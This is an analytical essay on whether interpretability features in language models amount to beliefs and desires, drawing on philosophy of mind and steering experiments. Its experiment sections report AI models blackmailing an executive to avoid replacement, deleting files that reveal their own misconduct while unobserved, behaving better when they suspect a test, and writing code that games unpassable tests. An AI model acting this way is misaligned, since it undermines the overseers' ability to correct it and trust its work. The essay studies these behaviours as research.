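Much of the enthusiasm for SAEs rested on what critics call the strong feature hypothesis, which holds that a model represents everything it computes with as directions, and that each direction has a single meaning people can understand. If so, a large enough dictionary would describe the model completely, and someone could search it for every belief and goal. The steering and ablation experiments support a weaker hypothesis, that models represent many things as directions. Intentional realism requires at most that beliefs and desires be among those things.

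Several reasons exist to doubt the strong version. Dictionaries overlap less as they grow, so they do not seem to be converging on a final list of features. In the limit, a dictionary could have one feature for every text in its training data and reconstruct each perfectly while explaining nothing. A model may also use variables that have no simple meaning in its input or output, such as the number of times it has repeated an internal step.

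Another objection is that a system can know something without having a separate state for it. A chess program may choose one move over another because it scored higher in a search through thousands of positions. We could say the program knows that the move is better, but it may have no state that represents why. Dennett called such knowledge tacit. If some of a model's beliefs are tacit, no dictionary will have features for them, however well the SAE is trained. Fodor's realism would then be wrong about those beliefs, but Dennett could still attribute them from behavior.

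Dictionary instability is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it seems. The artificial data that Korznikov and colleagues used was built to contain discrete features, and most of the SAEs still failed to find them. A model could likewise have a unique set of features that current methods only partly recover.

Defenders of SAEs can also give up the strong hypothesis and keep the method. Paulo and Belrose propose treating a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of a model's activations, one of several that researchers might use. A color, for example, can be described by its amounts of red, green and blue or by its hue, saturation and brightness. Both descriptions are accurate, and adjusting the values in either one changes the color predictably.

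This reply preserves the usefulness of features but makes it hard to say what each feature causes individually. Suppose the activation is (1, 1) and the model's output depends on the sum of the two numbers. One dictionary has the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both features are active. Removing either lowers the sum from 2 to 1, so each seems to contribute half of the effect. Another dictionary has the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and only the first feature is active. Removing it lowers the sum to 0, so it seems to be the only cause. Both experiments are correct, but they give different counts of the states responsible for the output.

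If later layers use only the sum, nothing in the model favors either count. But if some later neurons respond only to the first number and others only to the second, the first dictionary is the better description, because its features match the quantities the model uses separately. A realist who accepts that several dictionaries can be useful would therefore have to choose between them by how the rest of the network uses the activation. Neither reconstruction nor label quality measures this.

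## Experiments on features that resemble beliefs and goals

Golden Gate Claude kept mentioning the bridge, but this didn't show what the model believed or wanted. A bridge feature could be active while a model recommends the bridge, denies that it is red or translates a sentence about it. Some experiments have changed states that look more like beliefs or goals, such as those that track whether the model knows a person or that are active during a test. These changes can affect whether a model refuses to answer a question, gives harmful advice or resorts to blackmail. A realist can say that the experimenters changed a belief or a desire, while a sceptic can say that they changed something less than that, such as the topic, the style or the role the model was playing.

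### From concepts to attitudes

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers describes two gaps between a concept and an attitude. The first is between concepts and a proposition. If the concepts of killing and humans are both active, the model might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". The second is between a proposition and an attitude. A system that represents that members of some group are often denied loans might believe that this happens or have it as a goal.

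The first gap arises because a list of active features doesn't show how the concepts fit together. Suppose a model has one feature for each name and one for each country. "Greg lives in Italy and Maria lives in France" would activate the same four features as "Greg lives in France and Maria lives in Italy". A separate feature for each proposition would solve the problem, but with 1,000 names and 200 countries, the model would need 200,000 features just to record where people live, compared with 1,200 for the names and countries themselves. Chalmers thinks an SAE couldn't possibly have a feature for every proposition.

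He compares what current methods can supply:

| Method | What it offers | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | Can read whether a chosen proposition is true, as in a board game | Researchers must choose each proposition and know the right answers; no obvious way to read goals |
| SAEs | An open-ended list of active features, including unexpected ones | How concepts combine into propositions, and which attitude the model takes to them |
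| Locating and editing a stored fact | Evidence that changing one fact changes related answers | Works on one fact at a time and has not been extended to goals |

Probes can partly bridge the first gap. Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues in which one probe finds names in the activations, another finds countries, and a third determines which name goes with which country. The output is a list of propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". He suggests combining such probes with SAEs, though he thinks much work remains.

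Editing a fact in a model comes close to changing a belief, but the effects can be oddly limited. After researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it also generated advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. But when a prompt began "Rome has a tower called", the edited model did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who had changed their mind about where the tower is could name the city when asked about the tower, and the tower when asked about the city.

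Labels can also hide the second gap. A feature labelled "sycophancy" is active when a model flatters someone, but people can flatter without having the concept of flattery, let alone wanting to flatter. Chalmers suggests such a feature may correspond to a character trait or a tendency to behave in a certain way.

Theories of mental content typically say that what a state represents depends on what causes it, what it is used for, or both. The texts that activate a feature are evidence of what causes it, and steering is evidence of what it is used for. For desires, a specific kind of use matters. Roughly, a system desires an outcome if it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true, and making a model mention bridges doesn't test whether it acts this way.

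### Four standards for beliefs

Friedman and Duede summarize four standards that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed in 2024 for deciding whether an internal representation is a belief:

- **Accuracy:** it is generally true in cases where we would expect the system to have true beliefs, and its truth helps explain the system's success.
- **Coherence:** it fits logically with the system's other representations. For example, a system that represents a statement as true should represent its negation as false.
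- **Uniformity:** the system represents beliefs in the same way across different subjects.
- **Use:** it guides what the system does.

Much of the research on these standards looks for a "truth direction" in activation space that separates statements the model treats as true from those it treats as false. Levinstein and Herrmann showed that an early probe of this kind did well on affirmative statements but failed on negated ones. Bürger and colleagues later suggested that this happens because models track truth along two directions, one of which depends on whether the statement contains a negation.

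An invented example shows how this could mislead a probe. Suppose a model stores two numbers for each statement. The first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The second equals the first for affirmative statements but has the opposite sign for negated ones.

| Statement | True? | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Spain | no | −1 | −1 |
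| Paris is not in France | no | −1 | 1 |
| Paris is not in Spain | yes | 1 | −1 |

The two numbers are identical for affirmative statements, so a probe trained only on these could use either number or their sum. If it uses the second, it will misclassify every negated statement. If it uses the sum, which is zero for every negated statement, it will do no better than chance on them. The first number satisfies accuracy and coherence, but a researcher who tested only affirmative statements could not distinguish it from the second.

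Friedman and Duede add that "true" may be the wrong label even for a direction that handles negation. The direction might track what experts widely believe, or what seems reasonable, both of which nearly always match the truth in a typical dataset. Statements that are true but widely disbelieved would help distinguish these possibilities.

### Features for known and unknown names

The features that best meet the four standards concern whether a model knows about a person or thing. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted something as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They looked for features that were active on the last token of known names but not unknown ones, or the reverse. They chose the features that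 best separated known from unknown names in the category where each feature did worst.

One resulting feature was active on the known names "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on the unknown names "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The researchers also tested the features on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-name features were active more often on these songs, and the known-name features less often.

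To test whether the chat version of the smaller model uses these features, the researchers asked it 100 questions about unknown names, some of which it ordinarily refused to answer. When they amplified the unknown-name feature, it refused almost every question in all four categories. Amplifying the known-name feature made refusals slightly less common, and the model invented facts about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown. The researchers also altered the model's weights so that no layer could write in the unknown-name feature's direction. Refusals fell sharply, which is evidence that the direction contributes to refusals even when it isn't amplified. Steering had weaker effects in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

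The features also affect how the model looks up facts. Certain attention heads ordinarily retrieve facts about a name, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Amplifying the unknown-name feature reduced their attention even to known names, while amplifying the known-name feature increased it.

A realist could interpret the unknown-name feature as a belief with the content "I know nothing about this person". That content can be true or false, and the feature is usually active when it is true. The feature works for four kinds of name, which is some evidence of uniformity, and it influences both refusals and retrieval. The SAE was trained on the base model, before the training that encourages refusals, so the later training apparently gave an existing state a new use. A belief should behave this way, since a new aim can give an old belief new effects.

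On the thinner reading, the feature signals familiarity. People can find a name unfamiliar without forming any belief about what they know, and a signal like this could suppress retrieval and trigger refusals automatically. Ferrando and colleagues asked the model whether it was sure it knew each name, but its answers don't show which reading is right. Amplifying the unknown-name feature on known names made "yes" less likely relative to "no", as the belief reading predicts, but amplifying the known-name feature on unknown names had only a slight effect. Without steering, the model already leaned toward "yes" for unknown names, even though it refused some questions about them.

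A better test would give the model new evidence, such as a short biography of Wilson Brown in the prompt. A belief that one knows nothing about Brown should then disappear, and the model should answer from the biography. If the feature stayed active because the name is rare and still caused a refusal, it would look more like a familiarity signal. Another test would change the task. Someone who knows nothing about Brown should decline to state Brown's birthplace in an encyclopedia but can invent one in a short story. If amplifying the feature made the model refuse in both cases, a general tendency to refuse would explain the result better than a belief.

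Ferrando and colleagues found another feature that might represent uncertainty. Its strength just before an answer predicted whether the answer would be wrong, scoring 0.73 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. But it is also active on news reports that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation", where the investigators are uncertain, not the model. The feature may represent the idea that something is unknown, which often comes up when the model itself is unsure. Its success at predicting wrong answers isn't enough to show whether it represents this idea or the model's low degree of belief in its answer.

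### Features for a villainous character

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, raises a similar question about desires. A model trained on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as computer code with security flaws, sometimes becomes malicious on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. In one example, a user needed money quickly, and a version of GPT-4o trained on incorrect car-repair advice recommended robbing a bank.

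The researchers used an SAE with 2.1 million features to compare the model before and after this training. They took the 1,000 features whose activity increased most on a set of test questions, steered with each, and kept the ten that best controlled misbehavior. They limited the steering strength so that no more than 10 percent of answers were incoherent.

The most effective was a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on role-play prompts meant to get around safety training. Amplifying it made the original model misbehave, and steering in the opposite direction suppressed misbehavior in the retrained models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Amplifying a single feature in an aligned model made as many as 62 percent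 of its answers misaligned, and steering the other way brought misaligned models almost back to normal.

If we interpret the feature as a desire, it makes the model want to harm people. This would explain why training on bad car advice affects the model's financial advice, since a desire can guide action wherever there is a way to satisfy it. The feature's activity also increased when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad, before tests detected any misbehavior, much as a person can have a desire before acting on it.

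Wang and colleagues favor another explanation, that the feature represents a type of character. While learning to predict text, the model learned to imitate many characters, some of them villains. Villains are more likely to give bad advice, so training the model on bad advice makes it more likely to imitate a villain in other ways too. When the researchers amplified the feature, the model wrote in the style of a "comically evil character". Several of the other nine features represented sarcasm. Some retrained reasoning models also mentioned adopting a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the source of the features in their models and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

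The role reading has more support, and it explains how easily the behavior can be reversed. In a model that had learned to misbehave from insecure code, only 35 steps of training on correct health advice reduced misbehavior to 0.5 percent. It is easier to see why correct advice would restore the helpful assistant role than why it would remove a desire to do harm. But the two readings are compatible, because a model that plays a villain well has to choose actions that suit the villain's aims. The role may therefore include something that functions as a desire while the model is playing it.

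To test whether a feature acts like a desire to harm the user, experimenters could amplify it while changing which action does harm. In one scenario, deleting a file would ruin the user's work, and in another, keeping it would expose the user to fraud. A desire to harm the user should make the model delete the file in the first and keep it in the second. If the feature affected only style, the model might sound sinister in both without choosing the harmful action. Wang and colleagues found that different features produce different kinds of misbehavior. The toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while a sarcasm feature could increase factual errors. This shows that the features do more than make the model generally worse, but not that the model chooses actions to achieve a goal.

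### Features for being in a test

A model's belief that it is being tested would matter for AI safety, because a model that behaves well in tests might behave differently elsewhere. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes experiments on a model that often remarked that a scenario looked like a test. During training, several features became more active on the test scenarios, including ones labelled "fake or suspicious content" and "fictional content and entities". The researchers steered against ten such features and against four directions they had computed without the SAE, each by subtracting the activations on one prompt from those on another. In one pair, one prompt described the assistant as undergoing testing and the other described it as having a conversation.

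| Scenarios | Ordinarily mentions a test | Ordinarily misbehaves | Misbehaves when steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented temptations at work | over 80% | 0% | 0 to 9%, depending on the direction |
| 50 opportunities to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Opportunities for financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In the first set, steering against any of these directions made the model mention tests much less often. Ten random features at the same strength reduced these mentions by less and never caused misbehavior. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11 percent of these scenarios without steering, slightly more often than the newer model did under the strongest intervention.

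One scenario suggests that a state can affect a model's behavior without appearing in its text. The model could use a maintenance window, when nobody would record the deletion, to delete files that revealed its own misconduct. It ordinarily refused and said nothing about a test. When the researchers steered against the testing direction, it deleted the files. From the ordinary answer alone, they would have had little reason to suspect that a representation of testing was involved.

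A realist might say that the model believed it was in a test and behaved well partly for that reason. Anthropic considers several other explanations. The steering may have weakened the model's reasoning, or made it take every available action without considering the ethics. The directions might also combine the idea of a test with that of good behavior, though the researchers think this less likely, since neither the paired prompts nor the features' typical texts refer to ethics. Even if the state does represent being tested, it might simply remind the model of its principles, in which case its effect wouldn't depend on any wish to impress the examiners.

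A belief should have different effects when it combines with different goals. Suppose experimenters give a model one of two goals, *g*, and set the feature *f* to a high or a low value. They then measure how much the feature increases careful work:

$$E(g) = P(\text{careful} \mid do(f=\text{high}),\, g) - P(\text{careful} \mid do(f=\text{low}),\, g)$$

The model should impress whoever grades its tests if it has the first goal, and save its effort for tasks with real consequences if it has the second.

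| What the feature does | *E* when the goal is to impress graders | *E* when the goal is to save effort |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the model believe that it is in a test | positive | negative |
| Makes the model more cautious in general | positive | positive |
| Brings up the topic of fakes and fiction | about zero | about zero |

Only the belief reading predicts that the sign of the effect will change. The actual experiments used scenarios that gave the model an incentive to misbehave, where either the belief or general caution would make it behave better.

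The features' activity without steering also gives the belief reading some support. The researchers ran an earlier version of the model ten times on each of the 100 workplace prompts. In runs where the model did not mention a test, the features' activity was slightly better than chance at predicting whether it would misbehave. So the features may contribute to the model's behavior even without steering, but they explain little of the variation in it.

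### Emotion vectors and goals

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, report larger effects on behavior, using directions they found without an SAE. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, averaged the activations for each emotion, and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They then removed patterns that also varied in neutral text, and called the resulting direction for each emotion an emotion vector.

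In one experiment, an AI assistant learns from a company's email that another system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier version of the model because the final one too often recognized the scenario as a test.

| Steering | Rate of blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Toward "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Toward "calm" | 0% |
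| Away from "calm" | 66% |

Sofroniew and colleagues added a vector only 5 percent as long as the typical activation at its layer, though they steered throughout the scenario and not just at a few tokens. Ferrando and colleagues had used strengths of around twice the typical length. The smaller change makes it more plausible that the "desperate" vector has the same effect at ordinary strengths. Without steering, the vector was also more active in versions of the scenario that led to more blackmail.

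The same vector had a different effect in seven programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. As the researchers increased its strength from −10 to 10 percent of the typical length, the rate of cheating rose from about 5 percent to about 70 percent. In one task, the steered model wrote a shortcut that passed the tests but would give wrong answers on other inputs, and its text showed no obvious sign of desperation. This counts against the idea that the vector only changes the model's style.

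Like an attitude, the desperation vector therefore leads to different actions in different situations, but it doesn't determine what the model is desperate for. The goal seems to come from the rest of the prompt, and the vector affects how far the model will go to achieve it. In this respect, it is more like the strength of a desire than a desire with a particular content. Too much strength can also interfere with the goal. A moderate increase in the anger vector made blackmail more common, but a larger one sometimes made the model tell the whole company about the affair, so it could no longer use the secret as a threat.

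In another experiment, the model chose between pairs of activities, and the researchers used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, as in chess ratings. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity's description raised that activity's score by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen an activity over some alternative half the time, it would now choose it about 77 percent of the time with "blissful" and 15 percent with "hostile". This looks like a change in what the model wants, but it could also be a change in how the model represents the activity. Adding the word "delightful" to a description can make people choose an activity without changing what they want in general.

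It is also unclear whose emotions the vectors represent. They respond to the emotions of the user, the assistant and fictional characters, and follow whichever emotion is relevant to the current part of the text. Sofroniew and colleagues found no persistent state that recorded the assistant's emotions. They interpret the vectors as part of the model's general ability to represent characters, but argue that the vectors still matter because the model performs its tasks by playing the assistant. They call the results functional emotions and leave open whether the model feels anything.

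There is less evidence for states that specify a goal. Friedman and Duede note that few researchers have looked for desires inside language models. They also discuss Williams's work on intentions, which considers two candidates. One is a function vector, a list of numbers that encodes a task the model has picked up from examples in its prompt. The other is a feature for an output the model is planning, like the rhyme "rabbit" in the circuit-tracing experiments. Williams argues that these candidates meet some conditions for an intention, such as having abstract content that the model can fulfil in more than one way, but not others. Another condition is commitment, which means that an intention should resist reconsideration and fit with the system's other plans. A rhyme planned one line ahead gives little opportunity to test this.

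### Internal representations and behavior

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models represent the world but leave open whether the models have beliefs and desires. They argue that the models satisfy five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation: internal states should carry information, cause behavior, support familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection.

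The main example is a small model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. A probe could read the state of each square from the model's activations with an error rate of 1.7 percent. The probe's accuracy alone didn't show that the model represented the board, because the activations might have contained only the list of moves, and the probe might have worked out the board from them. So researchers changed the activations to represent a different piece on a square, and the model's predicted moves changed to match the altered board. "There is a black piece on this square" is a proposition, so the experiment is closer to a test of belief than amplifying a bridge feature.

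Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that SAEs partly address the worry about probes because their features come from the model's own activations, without labels from researchers. This advantage is limited because retraining a dictionary often produces different features, and researchers still need interventions to find out whether the model uses them.

Goldstein and Levinstein think that to have beliefs and desires, a system also needs stable dispositions to act. They ask whether a model's outputs are consistent enough to be best explained by its pursuing goals, and they find a model's behavior in games suggestive but not decisive. They are more optimistic about theories on which beliefs are inner representations, partly because researchers have only limited evidence about how models behave but "perfect internal access" to them.

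Friedman and Duede doubt that access to a model's internal states is enough, or even necessary, for deciding whether it has desires. On one account they discuss, a system that desires something tends to act to bring it about, attend to reasons for having it, and notice information about whether it has happened. These are patterns across many situations, so measuring one state in one situation can't reveal them. They want researchers to start with behavior across varied settings and use internal methods alongside it.

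In the experiments on persona and test-awareness features, the researchers could change a state precisely and measure a large or specific effect. But a role or a general tendency toward caution could explain the results about as well as a desire or a belief. Varying the model's goals and evidence would do more to distinguish these explanations than locating the state more precisely.

But studying behavior alone would also have been insufficient, because nothing in Claude's refusal to delete the incriminating files suggested that a representation of testing was involved. A model can also succeed at a task by relying on superficial patterns, so Millière and Buckner recommend combining carefully controlled behavioral experiments with causal studies of the model's internal mechanisms. Goldstein and Levinstein could accept this recommendation too, since their open question about stable dispositions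 is partly about behavior.

Inconsistent answers would be hard to interpret even with both kinds of evidence. Chalmers suggests that a model whose view of an issue changes with the wording of the question makes different judgments on different occasions. Friedman and Duede mention another possibility, that a believer's mind is fragmented and holds different beliefs in different contexts, which some philosophers also defend for people. On either view, changing a feature in one kind of prompt can show at most what the model believes in that setting.

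## Whether a feature acts because of what it represents

A state can have content and cause behavior without its content affecting what it causes. Dretske's example, which *Dretske and the causality of reasons* quotes, is a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. Her words mean something, but the glass would still have broken if she had sung nonsense at that pitch. The song meets two of Fodor's three conditions, since it has content and causal powers, but its content doesn't explain why the glass broke. Realists want a belief's content to help explain what the belief causes. When John goes to the store because he believes it sells milk, the fact that his belief is about milk should help explain where he goes.

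### How far a steered direction resembles the note

Later layers of a model multiply and add the numbers in an activation, and the same numbers have the same effect whatever they represent. If the "bridges" direction had come to track tunnels while the later layers stayed the same, clamping it would still make the model write about bridges. *It Is What You Think* describes the general worry that our mental states could lack their contents and still have the same effects. Fodor named this worry "epiphobia", after epiphenomena, which have causes but no effects.

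Yablo, in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, traces the worry to the exclusion principle, according to which anything distinct from the factors that already guarantee an outcome is irrelevant to it. In a Ray Bradbury novel, a boy points at dawn and believes that he makes the courthouse clock strike. The clock's cogwheels guarantee that it strikes, so his pointing is irrelevant. But the same reasoning seems to show that his decision to point is irrelevant to his finger's movement, because physical events in his body already guarantee it. In a language model, the numbers fix the probability of every next token, so what a feature represents seems irrelevant to the output.

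Some features have effects that fit their labels, whereas the breaking of a glass does not fit the meaning of the soprano's words. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) illustrates the difference with a map of Toronto. Someone who turns left where the map shows a left turn is using its information about the streets, but someone who can only use it to soak up spilled milk is not. Philosophers disagree about whether such a fit makes content a cause.

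### Stich's syntactic theory

In the early 1980s, Stich argued that a science of the mind does not need the notion of content. On his syntactic theory of mind, psychologists would describe mental states by their formal properties, as a programmer can describe how a computer rearranges symbols without mentioning what the symbols stand for. Researchers applying this approach to a language model would describe it in terms of directions, strengths and weights. "Bridges" would be a convenient name for one direction, but it would not help explain that direction's effects.

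Jones and colleagues, including Stich, set out an argument for this view. It uses Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that its rivers contain a compound called XYZ, which resembles water but isn't H₂O. Oscar lives on Earth and has an atom-for-atom double on Twin Earth. Oscar's belief that water is wet is about H₂O and his double's is about XYZ, so the two beliefs have different contents. But the two brains are in the same state and will produce the same movements. If a science should classify states by what they can cause, it should put these two beliefs in the same class, which means it should not classify beliefs by their ordinary content.

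A theory that leaves out content may miss what different systems have in common. A purely formal theory could list the numbers that make one model write about a bridge and the quite different numbers that do so in another, but it would still have to explain why the two sets belong together. Ognev and colleagues found that one label could often predict roughly what amplifying a feature would do in four different models. Stich's supporters can answer that the features play similar formal roles. But part of such a role is which inputs activate the feature, and the bridge feature responds to pictures and to text in several languages, whose obvious common property is that they are about the bridge.

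Stich himself came to doubt the argument from Twin Earth. Jones and colleagues note that he was no longer sure that scientific psychology must classify states only by what is in the brain.

### Fodor's laws about content

In "Making Mind Matter More" (1989), Fodor argued that a property is causally responsible for an effect if it figures in a causal law that covers the case. Psychological laws mention content because they concern what people want and which actions they believe will get it. These laws have exceptions and need a lower-level mechanism to implement them, but Fodor denied that the mechanism deprives content of its causal role. Similarly, a winding river erodes its outer bank through countless molecular collisions, but nobody concludes from this that the river's shape has no effect. Fodor had long held that such higher-level laws do not reduce to lower-level ones, as the Internet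 Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains.

A simple law for features might be that, other things being equal, amplifying a feature makes a model write about what the feature represents. The evidence for this is mixed. In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' test, the usual labels predicted steered text only somewhat better than guessing. Labels based on a feature's output did better, but they can't support the law, which is circular if we decide that a feature represents war because it promotes talk of war. We have to determine what a feature represents in some other way, such as from the texts that activate it. Jørgensen and Hansen's relabelled features are better evidence because their labels were based mainly on when the features were active.

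Twin Earth creates a problem for Fodor too, because he agreed that a science should classify states by their causal powers. He proposed that psychology use narrow content, which Oscar and his double share. It works like a rule that takes an environment and returns a truth condition, so the same thought is about H₂O on Earth and about XYZ on Twin Earth. But Jones and colleagues suspect that narrow content is neither true nor false until we add an environment. If so, narrow content fits Fodor's laws but doesn't meet his own requirement that beliefs be true or false.

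Bogdan (1989), in *Does Semantics Run the Psyche?*, objects that content alone seldom determines what a state does. People act on a remark because it is new, important or relevant to their plans, and a remark with the same meaning may have no effect on someone who already knew it. A feature's effect can also depend on context. Templeton and colleagues' California feature had a large effect on a question about a state capital but little on one about a basketball rivalry. Fodor could reply that psychological laws always combine several states, and that relevance depends on the content of a person's goals. This reply works well here because the two prompts asked for different things.

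### Dretske's structuring causes

Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, distinguishes two kinds of cause. A triggering cause comes before an effect and regularly leads to it. A structuring cause makes the triggering cause have that effect. When a room cools to 68 degrees and the furnace comes on, the drop in temperature is the triggering cause. The electrician's work in connecting the thermostat to the furnace is a structuring cause, because with different wiring the same drop could have opened the garage door.

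A duke stands up when the queen enters the room. We can ask what triggered his standing, which was her entrance, or why his belief that she has entered makes him stand rather than whistle. Dretske writes, in a passage discussed in *Dretske and the causality of reasons*, that explanations that cite a person's reasons always concern the second question. In his theory, learning gives an internal state control over a movement because of what the state indicates.

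Content could explain the broken glass in the same way. Suppose a theater trained its singers to shout "Fire!" on one very high note, and an engineer installed a glass that turns on the sprinklers when that pitch breaks it. The pitch would still break the glass, but the meaning of the shout would explain why the note turns on the sprinklers.

Training can do for a network what the engineer does for the theater. Take a feature *f* that is either 1 or 0 and a weight *w* that connects it to refusing a question. The probability of refusal is *r* = 1/(1 + e^(−*wf*)), and *w* starts at zero, so *r* is always 0.5 at first. Let *t* be 1 when the model should refuse and 0 when it should answer. With a learning rate η, one step of training on the standard loss changes the weight by

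$$\Delta w = \eta \times \text{average of } (t - r)\,f$$

The table compares a feature that tracks unknown names with one whose activity has nothing to do with whether the model knows the name.

| Name | *t* | Tracking feature: *f* | (*t* − *r*)*f* | Unrelated feature: *f* | (*t* − *r*)*f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson Brown (invented) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Michael Joordan (misspelled) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
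| Michael Jordan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Kobe Bryant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.25 | | 0 |

Training connects the first feature, but not the second, to refusals. The first feature comes to cause refusals because of what it tracks, as Dretske's account requires. Something similar may have happened in Gemma, where the unknown-name feature that Ferrando and colleagues found seems to have existed before the training that encourages refusals.

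One weakness of the account is that its formula includes *f* and *t* but not what *f* represents. If every unknown name in the training data is also a rare string of letters, training will produce the same weight whether the feature represents ignorance or rarity.

The more serious weakness is that a structuring cause explains how a connection arose, but the connection then works without it. A network that acquired the same weights by coincidence would refuse the same questions, even though no learning had given its states content. Dretske could accept this, because he wants content to explain why a state has its effect, and in this network it doesn't. But individual efficacy requires a fact about which of Alice's desires caused her to go to the office on a particular occasion. Her learning history may explain why either desire could have done so without settling which one did.

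*Dretske and the causality of reasons* objects that the thermostat merely reacts while the duke acts for a reason, and that this difference is hard to see in English, which uses "because" for both. Dutch has separate conjunctions for causes and reasons, and they are not interchangeable. This shows that Dutch speakers mark a difference, but reasons could still be one kind of cause.

### Yablo's proportional causes

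Yablo thinks a cause should contain enough to produce its effect and no more. His best-known example, which *Proportionality* (2021) retells, is Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck only at red targets. When Sophie pecks at a scarlet target, its being red is a better candidate for the cause than its being scarlet, since she would have pecked at any other shade of red.

Yablo says that one candidate cause screens off another if the effect would still have happened with the first and without the second. Redness screens off scarletness, for example. A proportional cause screens off every more specific version of itself and is not screened off by any less specific version.

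The test could apply to a hypothetical network that has four features for San Francisco and recommends a visit whenever their combined strength exceeds 1. On one occasion, the "cable cars" feature has a strength of 2 and the other three are at zero, so the network recommends a visit.

| Candidate cause | Result of the test |
|---|---|
| The exact activation | Too specific: many other activations would have had the same effect |
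| "Cable cars" at a strength of 2 | Too specific: "Alcatraz" at 2 would have had the same effect |
| A combined strength above 1 | Proportional |
| Activity in some feature for a city | Too broad: a feature for Paris would not have had the effect |

A direction that combines all four features may therefore match the proportional cause better than any single dictionary feature. But "a combined strength above 1" describes a sum of numbers without referring to San Francisco, so a follower of Stich can accept every result in the table without accepting that the features act because of what they represent.

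Yablo answers this kind of challenge by distinguishing thick attitudes from thin ones. A thick attitude includes an inner state that could produce the effect by itself. "This direction's being active and being about San Francisco" is thick, because the direction would have the same effect if it were about something else. A thin attitude, such as "the model's representing San Francisco, by whatever means", includes no such state, so it has no inner part that could screen it off from the effect.

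A thin attitude is a better candidate for the cause when the inner states that realize it are too varied to describe except as that attitude. In Yablo's example, he gets anxious whenever he believes he is in Paris. There are so many ways of thinking of oneself as being in Paris that no description of his inner states would cover all of them and nothing else.

If one direction carries a concept in every context, we can describe the cause simply by the direction's strength, and mentioning its content adds nothing to the explanation. The case for content's relevance is stronger if many directions produce the same effect and share little except what they represent. Shafran and Geva's finding that the best direction for a concept varies with context suggests that this is so. But a realist who wants one discrete state for each belief needs the same direction to work across contexts, so evidence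 of discreteness weakens this argument for the relevance of content.

A sceptic might demand that a genuine cause screen off every rival of any kind, and that no rival screen it off. Yablo calls this requirement superproportionality and shows that it would rule out most causes. If each candidate has an even chance of screening off any other, the chance that none meets the requirement is 56 percent with two candidates and 98 percent with five.

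Critics have mostly attacked the comparison with colors. *Crimson brain, red mind* argues that specific versions of one property must exclude one another, as scarlet and crimson do, and that nothing can be a specific version of more than one general property. *Determination and mental causation* (1997) also concludes that the comparison fails, and *Determining the Mental-to-Physical Relationship* (Coleman, 2025) raises problems for it and offers another theory. Activations seem to break the second rule, because one activation can represent a city, a language and a tone at once. Yablo also allows a looser relation, like that between being red and being both red and round, which fits activations better. But *Crimson brain, red mind* argues that loosening the relation would leave Yablo without a distinctive theory of how mind and body are related.

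The test in the table doesn't depend on colors, so the criticism doesn't apply to it. The reply to the exclusion principle is less secure, because it works only if representing San Francisco is in some sense part of the activation rather than a separate, competing cause.

### Harding's conditions and steered activations

A more practical approach is to ask what would show that a model represents something at all. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions on the activations that a model produces during a task:

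- **Information:** the activations carry information about a property of the input.
- **Use:** the model uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** an activation could, at least in principle, represent the property wrongly.

The measure of information is how much knowing the activation, *h*, reduces uncertainty about the property, *Z*:

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

where *H* is uncertainty in bits. If half of a set of texts are about the Golden Gate Bridge, *H*(*Z*) is 1. A feature that is active on exactly those texts removes all the uncertainty and carries 1 bit. If an experimenter clamps it to the same value on every text, its strength no longer depends on the text and it carries 0 bits.

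The clamped feature may still represent the bridge. Harding holds that a single activation carries information only as part of a larger pattern, and relative to a way of decoding that pattern. Clamping leaves the later layers unchanged, so they still process the feature as they would when the text is about the bridge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* discusses a similar case in which electrodes activate someone's mental representation of a dog. Most theorists don't want electrodes to affect what the representation means, and one proposal is that only its causes under normal conditions determine its content. On that proposal, the clamped feature still represents the bridge in a conversation about groceries, but falsely.

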